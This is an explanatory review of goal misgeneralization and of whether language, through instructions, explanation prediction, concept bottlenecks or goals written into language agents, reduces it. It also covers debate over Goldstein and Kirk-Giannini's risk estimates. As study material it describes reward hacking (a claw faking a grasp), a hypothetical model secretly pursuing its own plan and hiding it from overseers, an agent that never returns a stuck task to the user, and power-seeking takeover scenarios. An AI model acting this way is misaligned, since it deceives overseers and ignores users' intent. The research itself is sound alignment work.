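# Can Routing Learned Goals Through Language Reduce Goal Misgeneralization?

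## Goal misgeneralization and the places where language can enter

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Most work on it concerns reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to collect more reward. Goal misgeneralization can occur even when the reward is exactly right, if pursuing some other goal, called a proxy, earned about as much reward during training as pursuing the intended one.

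People avoid this kind of mistake partly by talking. Someone who asks a friend to fetch an object can say in one sentence that the shape matters and the colour doesn't, which many examples might fail to convey. Researchers have tried to give trained agents the same advantage by putting language somewhere between the training signal and the behaviour. Whether that works depends on what goes wrong without language.

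### Wrong goal, lost skill, wrong reward

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provided the first experimental demonstrations of goal misgeneralization. Its definition concerns an agent that has learned to maximize a reward R, the intended objective, and then meets situations unlike those in training (out of distribution). The agent misgeneralizes its goal if it now earns little of that reward because it still acts capably but appears to optimize a different reward R′.

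To define "appears to optimize" precisely, they compare two explanations of an agent's path. One treats the agent as pursuing some reward function, and the other treats it as a "device" that follows a fixed rule with no aim. If the path is more probable under the goal-directed explanation but the reward stays low, the goal has misgeneralized. This method worked well in a small grid world. It assigned a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked reliably to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 to a policy that had memorized one route and wandered once off it. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so there they showed only that a plausible wrong goal fits the behaviour.

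Goal misgeneralization is different from a plain loss of skill. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both failures in one agent in *Goal Misgeneralization*. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order and had learned to do so by following an expert partner. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully past every obstacle and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. Standing still or moving at random would have scored about 0 or 1. Their definition covers any learning system and adds the condition that the system must be able to carry out the intended goal in the new setting, perhaps after a little tuning. Otherwise, the failure counts as one of capability.

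Incompetence and goal misgeneralization need different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned model of the world and a learned model of reward. Improving the world model should fix incompetence, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement lets the agent plan more effectively towards the wrong goal.

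A wrongly specified reward is a third problem, and the easiest to confuse with a misgeneralized goal. Ngo and colleagues describe a simulated claw that people rewarded for grasping a ball. It learned to hover between the ball and the camera, where it seemed to be grasping the ball. That policy scored highly on its training reward, whereas a policy with a misgeneralized goal scores badly on its training reward as soon as the situation changes. Langosco and colleagues use this difference to tell the two problems apart. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same distinction in its list of ways a model can become misaligned.

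### The coin, the keys and the yellow line

CoinRun is a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the only reward in the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels that differed in layout but always had the coin at the far right, against a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agents still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin on the way.

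The agent might have learned to reach the end wall rather than to run right, so the researchers tested this by making the wall permeable. An agent whose goal was to reach the wall would have stopped there, but in all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimate just before the wall, so one training run had produced different wrong goals in two parts of the same system.

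The keys-and-chests agent moves through a maze, collects keys and uses one to open each chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and an agent that hunted for them did well. The researchers reversed the ratio in the test, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, and occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display. Collecting keys was a means to reward that came up more often than the reward itself, and the agent pursued it as if it were the goal.

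In both of these cases, it is obvious what the agent should have done. The yellow-line experiment is harder to judge. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way). The goal misgeneralized if the designers meant "line" but not if they meant "yellow thing", and the training reward is consistent with both.

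Agents do not always favour colour over shape, either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the maze in a simpler form and trained over 1,000 agents. They noticed that shrinking the image for the agent in the original maze had made lines invisible about half the time and gems about a fifth of the time, which is a reason to be careful with the 89% figure. Agents in the simpler maze still preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But many chose a green line over the yellow gem, and agents that differed only in the random seed used in training made different choices.

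The agents' apparent preference for shape mostly reflected an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Screens encode yellow as red plus green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel, and one that happened to rely on green will prefer a green line to a yellow gem. This explanation fit the data only moderately (R² of 0.56), and some agents' choices matched neither a shape preference nor reliance on one channel. For example, one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem.

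*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found the opposite preference in mazes, where shape influenced agents' choices more than colour did. Brown and Young trained agents to seek an object of one colour and shape, in some cases followed by a second such object, and then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Values learned for the first object persisted after training on the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Each training sequence had a single random seed, which is a real weakness given Ramanauskas and Şimşek's findings about seeds, though the number of sequences (108 in this part of the study) partly makes up for it.

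### Why reward cannot break the tie

If two goals lead to the same actions in every training situation, agents pursuing either goal receive the same reward, and more training on those situations won't separate the two. Shah and colleagues describe this as two settings of a network's parameters that perform equally well on the training data but differently on new data. Which setting training produces depends on the network's inductive bias (its built-in tendency to find some patterns more easily than others) and on chance, such as the random starting weights.

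Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the point into a proof. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if, under every condition available for training, the two goals have the same set of best policies. Suppose that somewhere outside training every policy that is best for the second goal is very poor for the first. Then a training method that may return any agent capable on the training conditions may return one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. The result concerns what can happen and gives no probability. It also depends on the method having no preference among equally capable agents. A method with some further reason to favour the intended goal escapes it, and words are one candidate for such a reason. (Changing the training data is another: with randomly placed coins in just 2% of levels, the CoinRun agents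 did far better.)

Goals can misgeneralize even when the training data isn't perfectly ambiguous. In a grid world built by Shah and colleagues, apples earned reward, monsters took it away, and shields gave protection but no reward. Agents trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept gathering shields at the expense of apples in longer episodes after the monsters were gone. The agents had been rewarded for eating apples in training, so the information was available to them, but overvaluing shields reduced their reward too little for training to correct it.

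### What a description adds

Probability theory gives a simple picture of how a sentence could break the tie. Treat the goal as something unknown, about which the learner has two kinds of evidence:

p(goal | data, words) ∝ p(data | goal) × p(words | goal) × p(goal)

The first factor measures how well each goal fits the rewarded behaviour, and the second how likely a speaker would be to use these words if that were the goal. The third, the prior, is the learner's bias before it has any evidence. Multiplying the first two factors assumes that, once the goal is fixed, the words don't depend on the data. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so dividing each goal's product by the total over all goals makes the results add up to one.

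Suppose a learner in the yellow-line maze starts with a prior of 0.8 that the goal is colour and 0.2 that it is shape. The training data fit both goals equally well. A person then describes what matters with the single word "shape", and such descriptions are right 95% of the time.

| Goal | Prior | Fit to data | Chance of hearing "shape" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.80 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
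| Shape | 0.20 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.83 |

One word raises the probability that the goal is shape from 0.2 to about 0.83, while more of the old training data would have left it at 0.2, however much was added. But a description that is right only 80% of the time just cancels the bias and leaves the two goals equally likely. And if the learner starts out assigning 99% probability to colour, the description that is right 95% of the time raises the probability of shape only to about 0.16.

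Some systems carry out this calculation explicitly. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) modelled an observer who watches a person and a robot fetch one of four gems and hears a request such as "Can you pass me the blue key?" They multiplied a prior over the gems by the probability of each move and the probability of the request, which they took from the language model GPT-3. The results correlated closely with human observers' guesses (R = 0.96), and the requests made the inference faster and less uncertain than actions alone. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) also gets the probability of a remark from a language model, by prompting it to play a person who wants a particular thing and measuring how likely it is to make that remark. For example, someone who wants cocoa is more likely to ask for something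 sweet than someone who wants noodles.

*How to talk so AI will learn* (2022) points out that speakers can refer to features and settings that are not physically present. A sentence can therefore separate goals that every available training situation confounds, which more observation of the same kind cannot do. But words are often ambiguous. In an example from *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025), a robot that hears only "Stay away" cannot tell whether to avoid the laptop, the table or the person. A demonstration in which the arm swings wide of the laptop can show that the instruction means the laptop. The product in the formula therefore lets language and demonstrations each resolve ambiguity in the other.

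All of this assumes that the learner understands the words and uses them. In the systems just described, the programmers guaranteed the use by writing the multiplication into the code, but an ordinary neural policy has no such built-in step. For a network that has never linked the word "shape" to anything in the scene, the word is equally likely under both goals, so the posterior equals the prior. A network that has made the link may still have learned to act without using it. The 0.83 therefore applies to an ideal listener, and experiments are needed to show how close a trained agent comes to it.

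### Where words can enter

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Luketina, Nardelli and colleagues, 2019) sorts earlier work by whether language is part of the task, as with instructions, or only helps an agent learn a task that it could in principle learn without language. For confounded goals, it is more useful to sort by where language enters and which factor of the formula it can change there. Language can enter in six main places.

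The most familiar place for language to enter is an instruction to the policy. The agent receives a sentence with each observation and chooses its action from both, so π(action | observation) becomes π(action | observation, sentence). A typical instruction in the survey is "Go to the red hat." Changing the sentence should change the agent's goal.

An agent can also be trained to predict language. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) gave an agent an extra output that generated short explanations during training, such as which feature made a chosen object right or wrong. The agent never reads the explanations and acts without them after training, so they can affect its behavior only by changing what the network learns to represent. In the formula, this is a shift in the network's bias, p(goal).

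A third possibility is to use language to determine what the learner attends to or what earns reward. Hwang and colleagues asked a language model which of the 19 numbers describing a robot's surroundings mattered for a given instruction, and trained the robot's reward function to stay constant when the others changed. A stricter filter would hide the irrelevant features from the policy. A maze agent that cannot see colour cannot pursue yellow things, so the filter sets the prior of that goal to zero, and it does the same to the intended goal if the filter is wrong. Using language as a source of reward changes the data factor, because the two goals may no longer earn the same reward. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) takes this approach, using feedback from a language model.

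A concept bottleneck builds the named quantities into the network itself. In the basic form, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied on knee X-rays and photographs of birds, there are two maps:

g: input → concepts, and f: concepts → output, so that the prediction is f(g(x)).

For the X-rays, g estimates ten quantities that radiologists use, such as the narrowing of the joint space and the presence of bone spurs, and f turns those ten numbers into a grade of arthritis. Training requires labels for both the concepts and the grade. Because f receives only the ten numbers, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that number and see how the grade changes. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani et al., 2024) applies the same construction to a policy, π(s) = f(g(s)), where g maps the state s to concepts and f maps concepts to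 an action. Its version of Pong, for example, needs seven concepts. If the list of concepts leaves out the proxy feature, the policy should have no way to pursue it, provided that each number encodes only the concept it is named for.

The goal may also be stored as text outside any trained policy. A language agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and stores its goals, beliefs and plans as sentences. The robot in *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* keeps a list of goals written as sentences and revises their probabilities as a person talks to it. People can read and edit such a list.

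The last place where language can enter exists only for language models. Developers fine-tune a model on examples of the behaviour they want, but those examples may be compatible with several motives, much as the yellow line was compatible with two goals. In an earlier stage, sometimes called midtraining, developers can train the model on documents that explain why they want the behaviour. The explanation is then already part of p(goal) when fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples begins.

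### What counts as success

The test for all six proposals is what the agent pursues when features that were confounded in training no longer occur together. We cannot determine this from reward on the training tasks, or from the agent's description of what it is doing, even if that description is correct. In a clean design by Lampinen and colleagues, one object in the training room differed from the rest in colour, shape and texture, so an agent could succeed by attending to any of the three. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape, a third in texture, and a fourth in none of these. The agent's choice shows which feature it had learned to use.

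An agent's choices in such a deconfounded test mean little unless the agent is still competent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek checked this by episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. An agent may also run into an object by accident. Their agents stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time on the way to the one they were pursuing, so a rate of 80% already counts as a full preference.

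Even with careful statistics, a test can only separate the features that its designers thought of. The original choice between a yellow gem and a red line separated colour from shape as people see them. But only the gem had any green in its colour code, so an agent that chose it might have been pursuing yellow things or anything that registers in the green channel. The test could not distinguish these two goals until Ramanauskas and Şimşek replaced the red line with a green one.

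## The view that a goal written in words removes the ambiguity

The agents that hoarded keys had to learn their goal from reward. Designers could instead write the goal down, an approach the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend in *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* (2023). They argue that language agents reduce or eliminate the problems of badly specified rewards, misgeneralized goals, and the difficulty of explaining why a system acted as it did. On their view, designers give a language agent a goal by writing that goal into it, which is a stronger claim than that the words are useful evidence about its goal.

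### How a language agent works

A language agent's program stores the agent's goals, beliefs and plans as text, and decides which sentences to send to the language model and what to do with the reply. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini liken the model to a cerebral cortex because it does most of the agent's cognitive processing. But the model can't form memories or carry out long plans on its own, so the program and its files provide those abilities.

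Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues filled with "generative agents" in 2023. Each resident starts with a written backstory that covers their job, relationships and goals. The program records what the resident observes as plain statements in a "memory stream". The stream soon becomes too long to use whole, so the program prompts the language model (GPT-3.5 Turbo) to score memories for importance and pick out the relevant ones. In a step called reflection, the model draws broader conclusions about the resident's values and relationships, and the program adds these to the stream. Each day the model turns the important memories into a detailed plan. The plan also goes into the stream, and the model can revise it when something unexpected happens.

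One resident, Sam Moore, woke up with the goal of running in a local election. He spent the day asking people for their votes, and by the end the whole town was discussing his chances. Nobody had trained Sam to campaign or rewarded him for winning votes. The model's weights don't change while the agents run, so any difference between Sam and his neighbours is in the text.

### The argument step by step

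Applied to goal misgeneralization, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The designers give the agent its goal as a sentence, and the program supplies that sentence when the agent plans.
2. The sentence has a clear meaning even in situations unlike any the agent has met.
3. The language model makes plans that serve the goal, understood in that way.
4. So the agent pursues the intended goal in new situations too.

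Under the first premise, the cause of the failures in CoinRun and the mazes is absent. A language agent does not need reward in the maze to acquire its goal, so a coincidence in the maze cannot shape that goal. In the formula for combining evidence, the ambiguous data drop out, and all the information comes from the words.

The second and third premises depend on what the model learned before anyone put it in an agent, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call common sense. There is good reason to expect this to help, because the text used to train language models describes red squares, blue squares and red circles, which gives a model ample chance to learn the difference between colour and shape. A maze in which the two coincide does not undo that. *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* defends the related claim that linguistic communication is highly valuable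 for aligning the values of different actors.

The argument requires only that language agents behave as though they have beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are sympathetic to the idea that the agents really have them, but their argument doesn't depend on it.

They apply the same reasoning to badly specified rewards. In one experiment they describe, researchers wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside. The robot learned to flip the red brick over instead. A language agent would receive the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and models such as GPT-4 can already tell that flipping a brick is a bad way to do that.

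### The keys and the yellow line again

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini divide misgeneralized goals into two kinds. In the first, an agent learns to value a means as if it were an end. Rewarding an agent for reaching a goal also rewards whatever reliably leads there, so training tends to produce agents that pursue the means for its own sake. Collecting keys is a harmless example, but power is a means to almost any end, so an agent that cannot separate means from ends might learn to seek power too.

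A language agent in the keys-and-chests maze would start with the goal of opening chests and the information that keys open them. When it notices that keys are plentiful, it should plan to collect only as many as it needs, because a language model can infer that spare keys won't open more chests. The goal and the fact about keys are separate sentences, and the fact matters only as long as it helps the agent open chests. The original agent had a single network trained with reward, and nothing in its training forced it to keep the goal separate from the fact.

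The paper reports no experiment on this. A commenter on the online draft put the question to GPT-4, which described taking only two keys. The commenter had to specify that any key opens any chest and that each key works only once. This is weak evidence because GPT-4 described the right plan in answer to one question but did not carry it out in a maze. One author agreed in reply that the paper's claims about safety would need empirical testing.

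The second kind of failure involves features that occur together, such as the colour and shape of the yellow diagonal line. Designers can tell a language agent which feature matters, and the agent can then act on that distinction even if it has never seen one feature without the other in its own environment.

This solution works best when the designers have noticed the ambiguity. Suppose they write "Go to the yellow diagonal line", which is how most people would describe the target. The sentence specifies both color and shape, so an agent that meets a yellow gem and a red line cannot follow it to the letter. The model has to choose between them, as the maze agent's network did. Unlike the network, though, the model can try to work out what the designers meant, and they can correct a wrong choice by editing the sentence instead of retraining the agent.

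### From 10% to 0.05% or 1.9%

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also estimate how much language agents reduce the risk of catastrophe. Their estimates concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they think of as an agent that can make and effectively pursue complex long-term plans for a wide range of goals. They start from four propositions to which Carlsmith assigned probabilities in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Each probability assumes that AGI arrives and that the earlier propositions are true. Multiplying the probabilities gives about a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe in which humans lose control of AGI.

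Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that language agents make the first and third propositions "very substantially" less likely and the second "moderately" less likely. In one illustration, "very substantially" means a 90% reduction and "moderately" means a 50% reduction. In another, the reductions are 50% and 25%.

| Proposition | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Small reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
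| 1. AGI with an acceptably low chance of seeking power is much harder to build than AGI without | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 2. Some AGI systems meet inputs that cause them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| 3. This permanently disempowers humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 4. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **All four** | **about 10%** | **about 0.05%** | **about 1.9%** |

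The first set of reductions divides the risk by 200 and the second by a little more than 5. The paper's overall recommendation, a reduction of about a factor of ten, falls between them. These figures illustrate how much the conclusion depends on the meaning of two adverbs, and the paper says that precise probabilities are difficult to assign.

Only part of the reduction comes from clearer goals. Proposition 3 becomes less likely because people or weaker AI systems can read an agent's plans and disable it if it plans to seek power. With Carlsmith's original 0.40 for that proposition, the two totals become about 0.5% and 3.7%.

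The reductions also depend heavily on a forecast that language agents will be widely used. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect this because such agents are more capable, easier to use and easier to understand than rival designs, and because their safety will attract investment. If Carlsmith's 0.40 still applied to every other kind of AGI, even perfectly safe language agents would have to make up 90% of AGI systems to bring the average down to 0.04.

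Neither total covers people who deliberately misuse AI, and Inchul Yum (2024) published a reply based on that omission. Yum accepts that language agents are easier to align but argues that this makes them more dangerous overall, because malicious people can control them more easily too. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, agrees that misuse is a serious risk but objects to how Yum weighs good outcomes against bad ones. Many of the outcomes Yum lists, such as better cancer detection and wider surveillance, depend on advances that will probably happen whether or not anyone solves alignment, so the comparison should count only the difference that alignment makes. Yum's list also includes advanced bioweapons but leaves out a catastrophe from misaligned AI, which language agents are meant to prevent. His examples of harmless misalignment, such as an assistant that gives an unhelpful answer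 about where to find cheese, involve simple systems, not capable agents with the wrong goal.

Yum grants that written goals make agents easier to align, so he doesn't test the premises in his reply. Commenters on the online versions of the paper disputed those premises more directly.

### What a sentence leaves out

The commenter who tried the keys question on GPT-4 also challenged the first premise. BabyAGI, an early language agent, keeps a queue of tasks. A programmer could add a function that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it when the agent retrieves it. The file would be in plain English, but anyone who read it literally would mistake each goal for its opposite. A co-author replied that the stored words don't need their ordinary meanings if someone examining the program can work out how to translate them.

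That reply deals with the program, but the effect of a stored sentence also depends on the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that much of what happens inside the model is uninterpretable. They compare it to the human brain, whose neurons are also hard to interpret, although people still explain one another's actions in terms of beliefs and desires.

A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's paper asked how much of a person's real beliefs and desires text can capture, since a human planner can draw on whatever is encoded in the brain, while a language agent would have only the written version. One author replied that human beliefs may also have a sentence-like structure, and that a program could attach probabilities to the stored sentences. This reply concerns the format of beliefs and desires, and doesn't show that anyone can write down everything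 they want.

In practice, people leave out most of what they want when they put a goal into words. Someone who asks an agent to organize a Valentine's Day party (one of the paper's examples) also wants it to stay within budget and not upset the neighbours, but may mention neither. The model has to supply these conditions from common sense. It will often get them right, much more often than a network trained only in a maze would, but it still relies on its own biases to fill a gap in the evidence. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest adding constraints such as "Do not harm humans". That helps with the cases the designers have in mind, but the model still has to decide what counts as harm.

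The worry that such systems may not cope with natural variation in commands has less force. When a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum raised it, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini pointed to GPT-4's ability to understand different phrasings of the same request. They added that they claim only a reduction in risk, not a guarantee of safety.

The Alignment Forum commenter also asked what happens when the world changes so much that the model lacks an important concept, since waiting for people to invent the concept, write about it and retrain the model might take too long. A co-author replied that new concepts appear slowly enough for retraining to keep up, and that new facts about the world would be a harder problem.

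In the journal version, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a longer answer, prompted by a referee. They imagine a language agent in charge of a submersible that mines the seabed, out of contact with any human. It discovers an unknown and apparently intelligent form of life, which the mining harms. They think the agent could reason about its discovery without having a word for it, by using a description such as "new lifeform". But they accept that there is "a real danger" that the agent would carry on mining, and that this could count as a form of goal misgeneralization. They reply that a human might do the same, that designers could add automatic oversight, and that the agent would probably still leave a readable account of its reasoning.

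This is a significant concession, because the agent has the right goal in its file and understands every word, but "extract minerals" doesn't settle what to do about a form of life that nobody knew existed. The second premise therefore holds for familiar changes in a situation, such as a maze with more keys, but becomes doubtful for unfamiliar ones. The comparison with a human miner shows at most that a language agent would do no worse than a person with the same orders.

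### Goals inside the model

The third premise fails if the language model has goals of its own. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise this objection themselves, imagining an advanced model called GPT-10 that receives the goal of organizing the Valentine's Day party but writes a plan that secretly serves another purpose.

They give two reasons to think this unlikely. Nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent or how that agent works, so it has no incentive to mislead and no way to know which answers would be useful to it. And because its weights don't change while the agent runs, it could pursue a long-term plan only by storing information in the agent's memory, where people could read it. (They also discount evidence from Turpin and colleagues that models can leave the real influences on an answer out of their stated reasoning, partly because GPT-4 did not repeat the error when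 they tried it.)

As further protection, they suggest that developers keep a model like GPT-4 for reasoning and improve the agent's memory, speed and tools instead. If developers use a stronger model, GPT-4 could rate how dangerous each plan is, or the agent could act only when ten copies of the stronger model recommend the same plan.

Another commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed the claim that the model lacks information about its role. Developers already adjusted models such as GPT-4 by evaluating their behaviour on relatively long tasks. The commenter argued that this training in effect informs the model that it will be the basis of an agent. The commenter also argued that it brings back goal misgeneralization, because the model may learn policies that generalize badly elsewhere.

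Kirk-Giannini replied that even a model with agent-like tendencies would have to do three difficult things: realize that a prompt came from a language agent, form a plan to manipulate that agent, and store the plan where it could find it again but people could not. A different commenter thought the first and third were easier than they sound. A long prompt that lists earlier attempts at a problem, in the model's own style, is a strong clue that the model is running in a loop. And a model that would arrive at the same plan every time it sees a similar prompt doesn't need to store it.

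Most of this debate concerns deliberate deception, but the commenter's point about training doesn't depend on it. A model may have learned a habit that worked well in training and apply it wherever a prompt looks similar, without any secret plan or understanding of the agent around it. Searching the memory files for hidden plans would then find nothing.

The third premise also requires the model to interpret the stored goal consistently from one call to the next. Perrier and Bennett argue in *Position* (2025) that language model agents have defects that undermine their identity, continuity and consistency, and that developers should measure these properties before, during and after deployment. If the model interprets the same sentence differently on different days, the agent's effective goal changes even though the file doesn't.

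### Agents whose models have learned from reward

Some researchers still design agents much as the 2023 paper describes. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) defines an agent template as a set of functions, which language models carry out, and the interactions between them. It takes its templates from models of human cognition and established AI algorithms. Someone who builds an agent this way can keep its goals in a file and trace which part of the program uses them.

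But agents in 2026 run on much stronger models than GPT-4, and developers train these models by reinforcement learning on agent tasks. The weights can still be fixed while the agent runs, as in Smallville, but reward has already shaped how the model responds when it receives a goal and a set of tools. A model with this much practice as an agent is also likely to have some information about its role.

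The essay *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* describes how such training could go wrong. A model that gets stuck on a task in a training environment could tell the user that it is stuck, or it could look for an illegitimate way to complete the task. If the designers forgot to include a simulated user, the model has nobody to tell, and training never reinforces the first option. Only behaviours that involve sticking with the task can earn reward, so after enough training the model learns to keep working on the task in all circumstances.

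"Do what the user wants" and "never hand the task back" are confounded in that environment, just as yellow and diagonal were in the maze. After training, a user may give the agent a clear instruction that includes a request to stop and ask when it gets stuck. The program will store the instruction and the model will read it, but the model may still keep working without asking. The essay proposes this mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs. If it does occur, the first two premises can be true while the third is false.

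Kirk-Giannini has an answer to examples of this kind. When the commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that developers would train models specifically to act as agents, he replied that such a model, left to operate in the world, is not what the paper means by a language agent. The claim is that some ways of setting up a language agent are safer, and unsafe alternatives don't refute it. The commenter responded that it then matters a lot which kind people build. The commenter is right where the estimates are concerned, because they assume that the safer kind will be common.

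A more carefully worded goal may not be enough for a model that has learned never to return a task to the user. Developers could add a simulated user to the training environment and reward the model for asking when it should, so that the training data would distinguish between the two goals.

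## The view that verbal explanations during training select the goal

The agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained to generate explanations have no words to read when they act, whereas a language agent has to read its goal each time it plans. Any benefit from generating explanations must therefore come from what the agents' networks learned to represent during training. If two goals earn the same reward, those representations could determine which one an agent learns.

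The idea comes partly from psychology. People who explain a solution to themselves often generalize better afterwards, even if nobody tells them whether the explanation was right. Explanations also draw a learner's attention to causes that will matter again in other situations. The question was whether a network that starts with no knowledge of language could benefit similarly.

### An output that the agent never reads

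The agent is a neural network with a shared trunk and several small output networks, called heads. The trunk contains a visual encoder, which turns the current image into a list of numbers, and a memory, which combines those numbers with what the agent saw earlier. One head chooses an action, another estimates future reward, and the explanation head produces a sentence from the same trunk output that the other two use.

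Training minimizes a weighted sum of errors:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.033 × explanation loss

The explanation loss is the sum of −log p(word) over the words of the correct sentence, where p(word) is the probability the head gave to that word. Lampinen and colleagues chose the weight to give the two terms roughly equal influence early in training, and raised it to 0.2 for one harder set of tasks. In the flat grid worlds, another term trained the agent to reconstruct its input image.

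To reduce the explanation loss, training has to adjust the trunk as well as the head, because the head can't identify a triangle if the trunk has discarded the object's shape. The policy uses the same trunk, so it can also use the information about shape.

The loss does not force the policy to use that information, though. A network could represent shape, produce perfect sentences about shape, and still pick objects by colour. If colour and shape always agree in training, this network can have the same total loss as one that picks objects by shape. The objective is still ambiguous, so the method depends on networks tending to base their decisions on features they have already learned for another purpose. The impossibility proof by Friedl and colleagues does not rule out such a tendency, but experiments are needed to determine whether it is strong enough.

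### Finding the odd one out

In the basic task, the agent enters a room with four objects and earns a reward of 1 for choosing the one that differs from the rest. The objects vary in colour, texture, position and either shape (in a flat grid world) or size (in a 3D world that the agent sees in first person). The odd one out is unique along only one of these dimensions. Values along the other dimensions come in pairs, such as two pentagons and two triangles, so an agent that looks at just three objects can't tell which is the odd one out.

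The environment's program generated two kinds of explanation. A property explanation described an object when the agent came close to it, as in "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". A reward explanation followed the agent's choice and gave the reason for the result, such as "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". After a wrong choice, it listed the features that the chosen object shared with others.

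Agents that learned to predict both kinds of explanation chose correctly 91.3% of the time in the 2D world and 92.7% in the 3D world. Agents trained without explanations scored 61.9% and 29.5%, where random choice would give 25%. The explanation loss fell early in training, well before the agents mastered the task, which fits the idea that the agents learned the features first and the policy then used them.

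The 61.9% combines uneven results across features. Agents without explanations quickly learned to spot an object in a unique position and partly learned to use colour, but they hardly learned shape or texture. In a version where only shape or texture could matter, they made some progress, so the easier features had apparently been keeping them from learning the harder ones. In a version where only position and colour could matter, explanations did not help.

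These agents failed to learn the task, which is different from learning the wrong goal. Over many rooms, the reward did distinguish the four dimensions. But when reward can't distinguish between goals, the same preference for easy features can determine which one an agent learns.

### Three features that always go together

The central experiment removed that information from the reward. In every training room, the target was unique in colour, shape and texture at once. One group of agents received no explanations. The other three learned to predict property and reward explanations that mentioned only colour, only shape or only texture. All four groups then took the deconfounded test described earlier, in which each feature singles out a different object.

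| Feature | Chosen by agents without explanations | Chosen by agents that had predicted explanations of this feature |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 55.4% (± 2.6) | 95.5% (± 0.9) |
| Shape | 24.2% (± 7.6) | 87.5% (± 2.9) |
| Texture | 15.4% (± 6.7) | 86.2% (± 0.9) |

The figures in brackets are standard deviations across three training runs per group. Agents without explanations favoured colour, though far from exclusively. This preference isn't universal, since agents in Brown and Young's mazes leaned towards shape. Agents that had predicted explanations during training followed the explained feature more than 85% of the time, even though they had no sentence to read during the test and the training reward didn't favour that feature over the other two.

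The three groups given explanations had the same kind of rooms, the same reward and the same form of sentence. The sentences mentioned a different feature for each group, and the agents' choices differed accordingly. The explanations therefore did more than make the agents more decisive, as any extra training signal might have.

The effect can be roughly compared with the yellow-line maze example, where a description that was right 95% of the time multiplied the odds in favour of shape by 19. Without explanations, the odds of choosing shape over colour in this experiment were 24.2 to 55.4, or about 0.44. With explanations of shape, they were at least 87.5 to 12.5, or 7, so the explanations multiplied the odds by at least 16. Choice rates aren't degrees of belief, but the comparison suggests that predicting explanations affected these agents about as much as a fairly reliable description would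 affect an ideal listener.

Three runs per group are few, given how much the random seed mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments. The differences are far too large to be noise, and the small standard deviations imply that all nine runs with explanations followed the explained feature. But nine successes out of nine are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). A designer who trains a single agent would want to rule out much lower failure rates than that.

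The method depended on variety in the agent's experience across training rooms, which separated the meanings of the words even though reward did not separate the features. The target was always unique in all three features, but the values changed from room to room. A triangle could be red in one room and lavender in the next, so the network could learn that "triangle" refers to shape. The yellow-line maze lacked this variety, because every target there was both yellow and a diagonal line. An agent that learned its first words in that maze could produce "line" correctly by detecting yellow.

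### The same effect in agents that imitate

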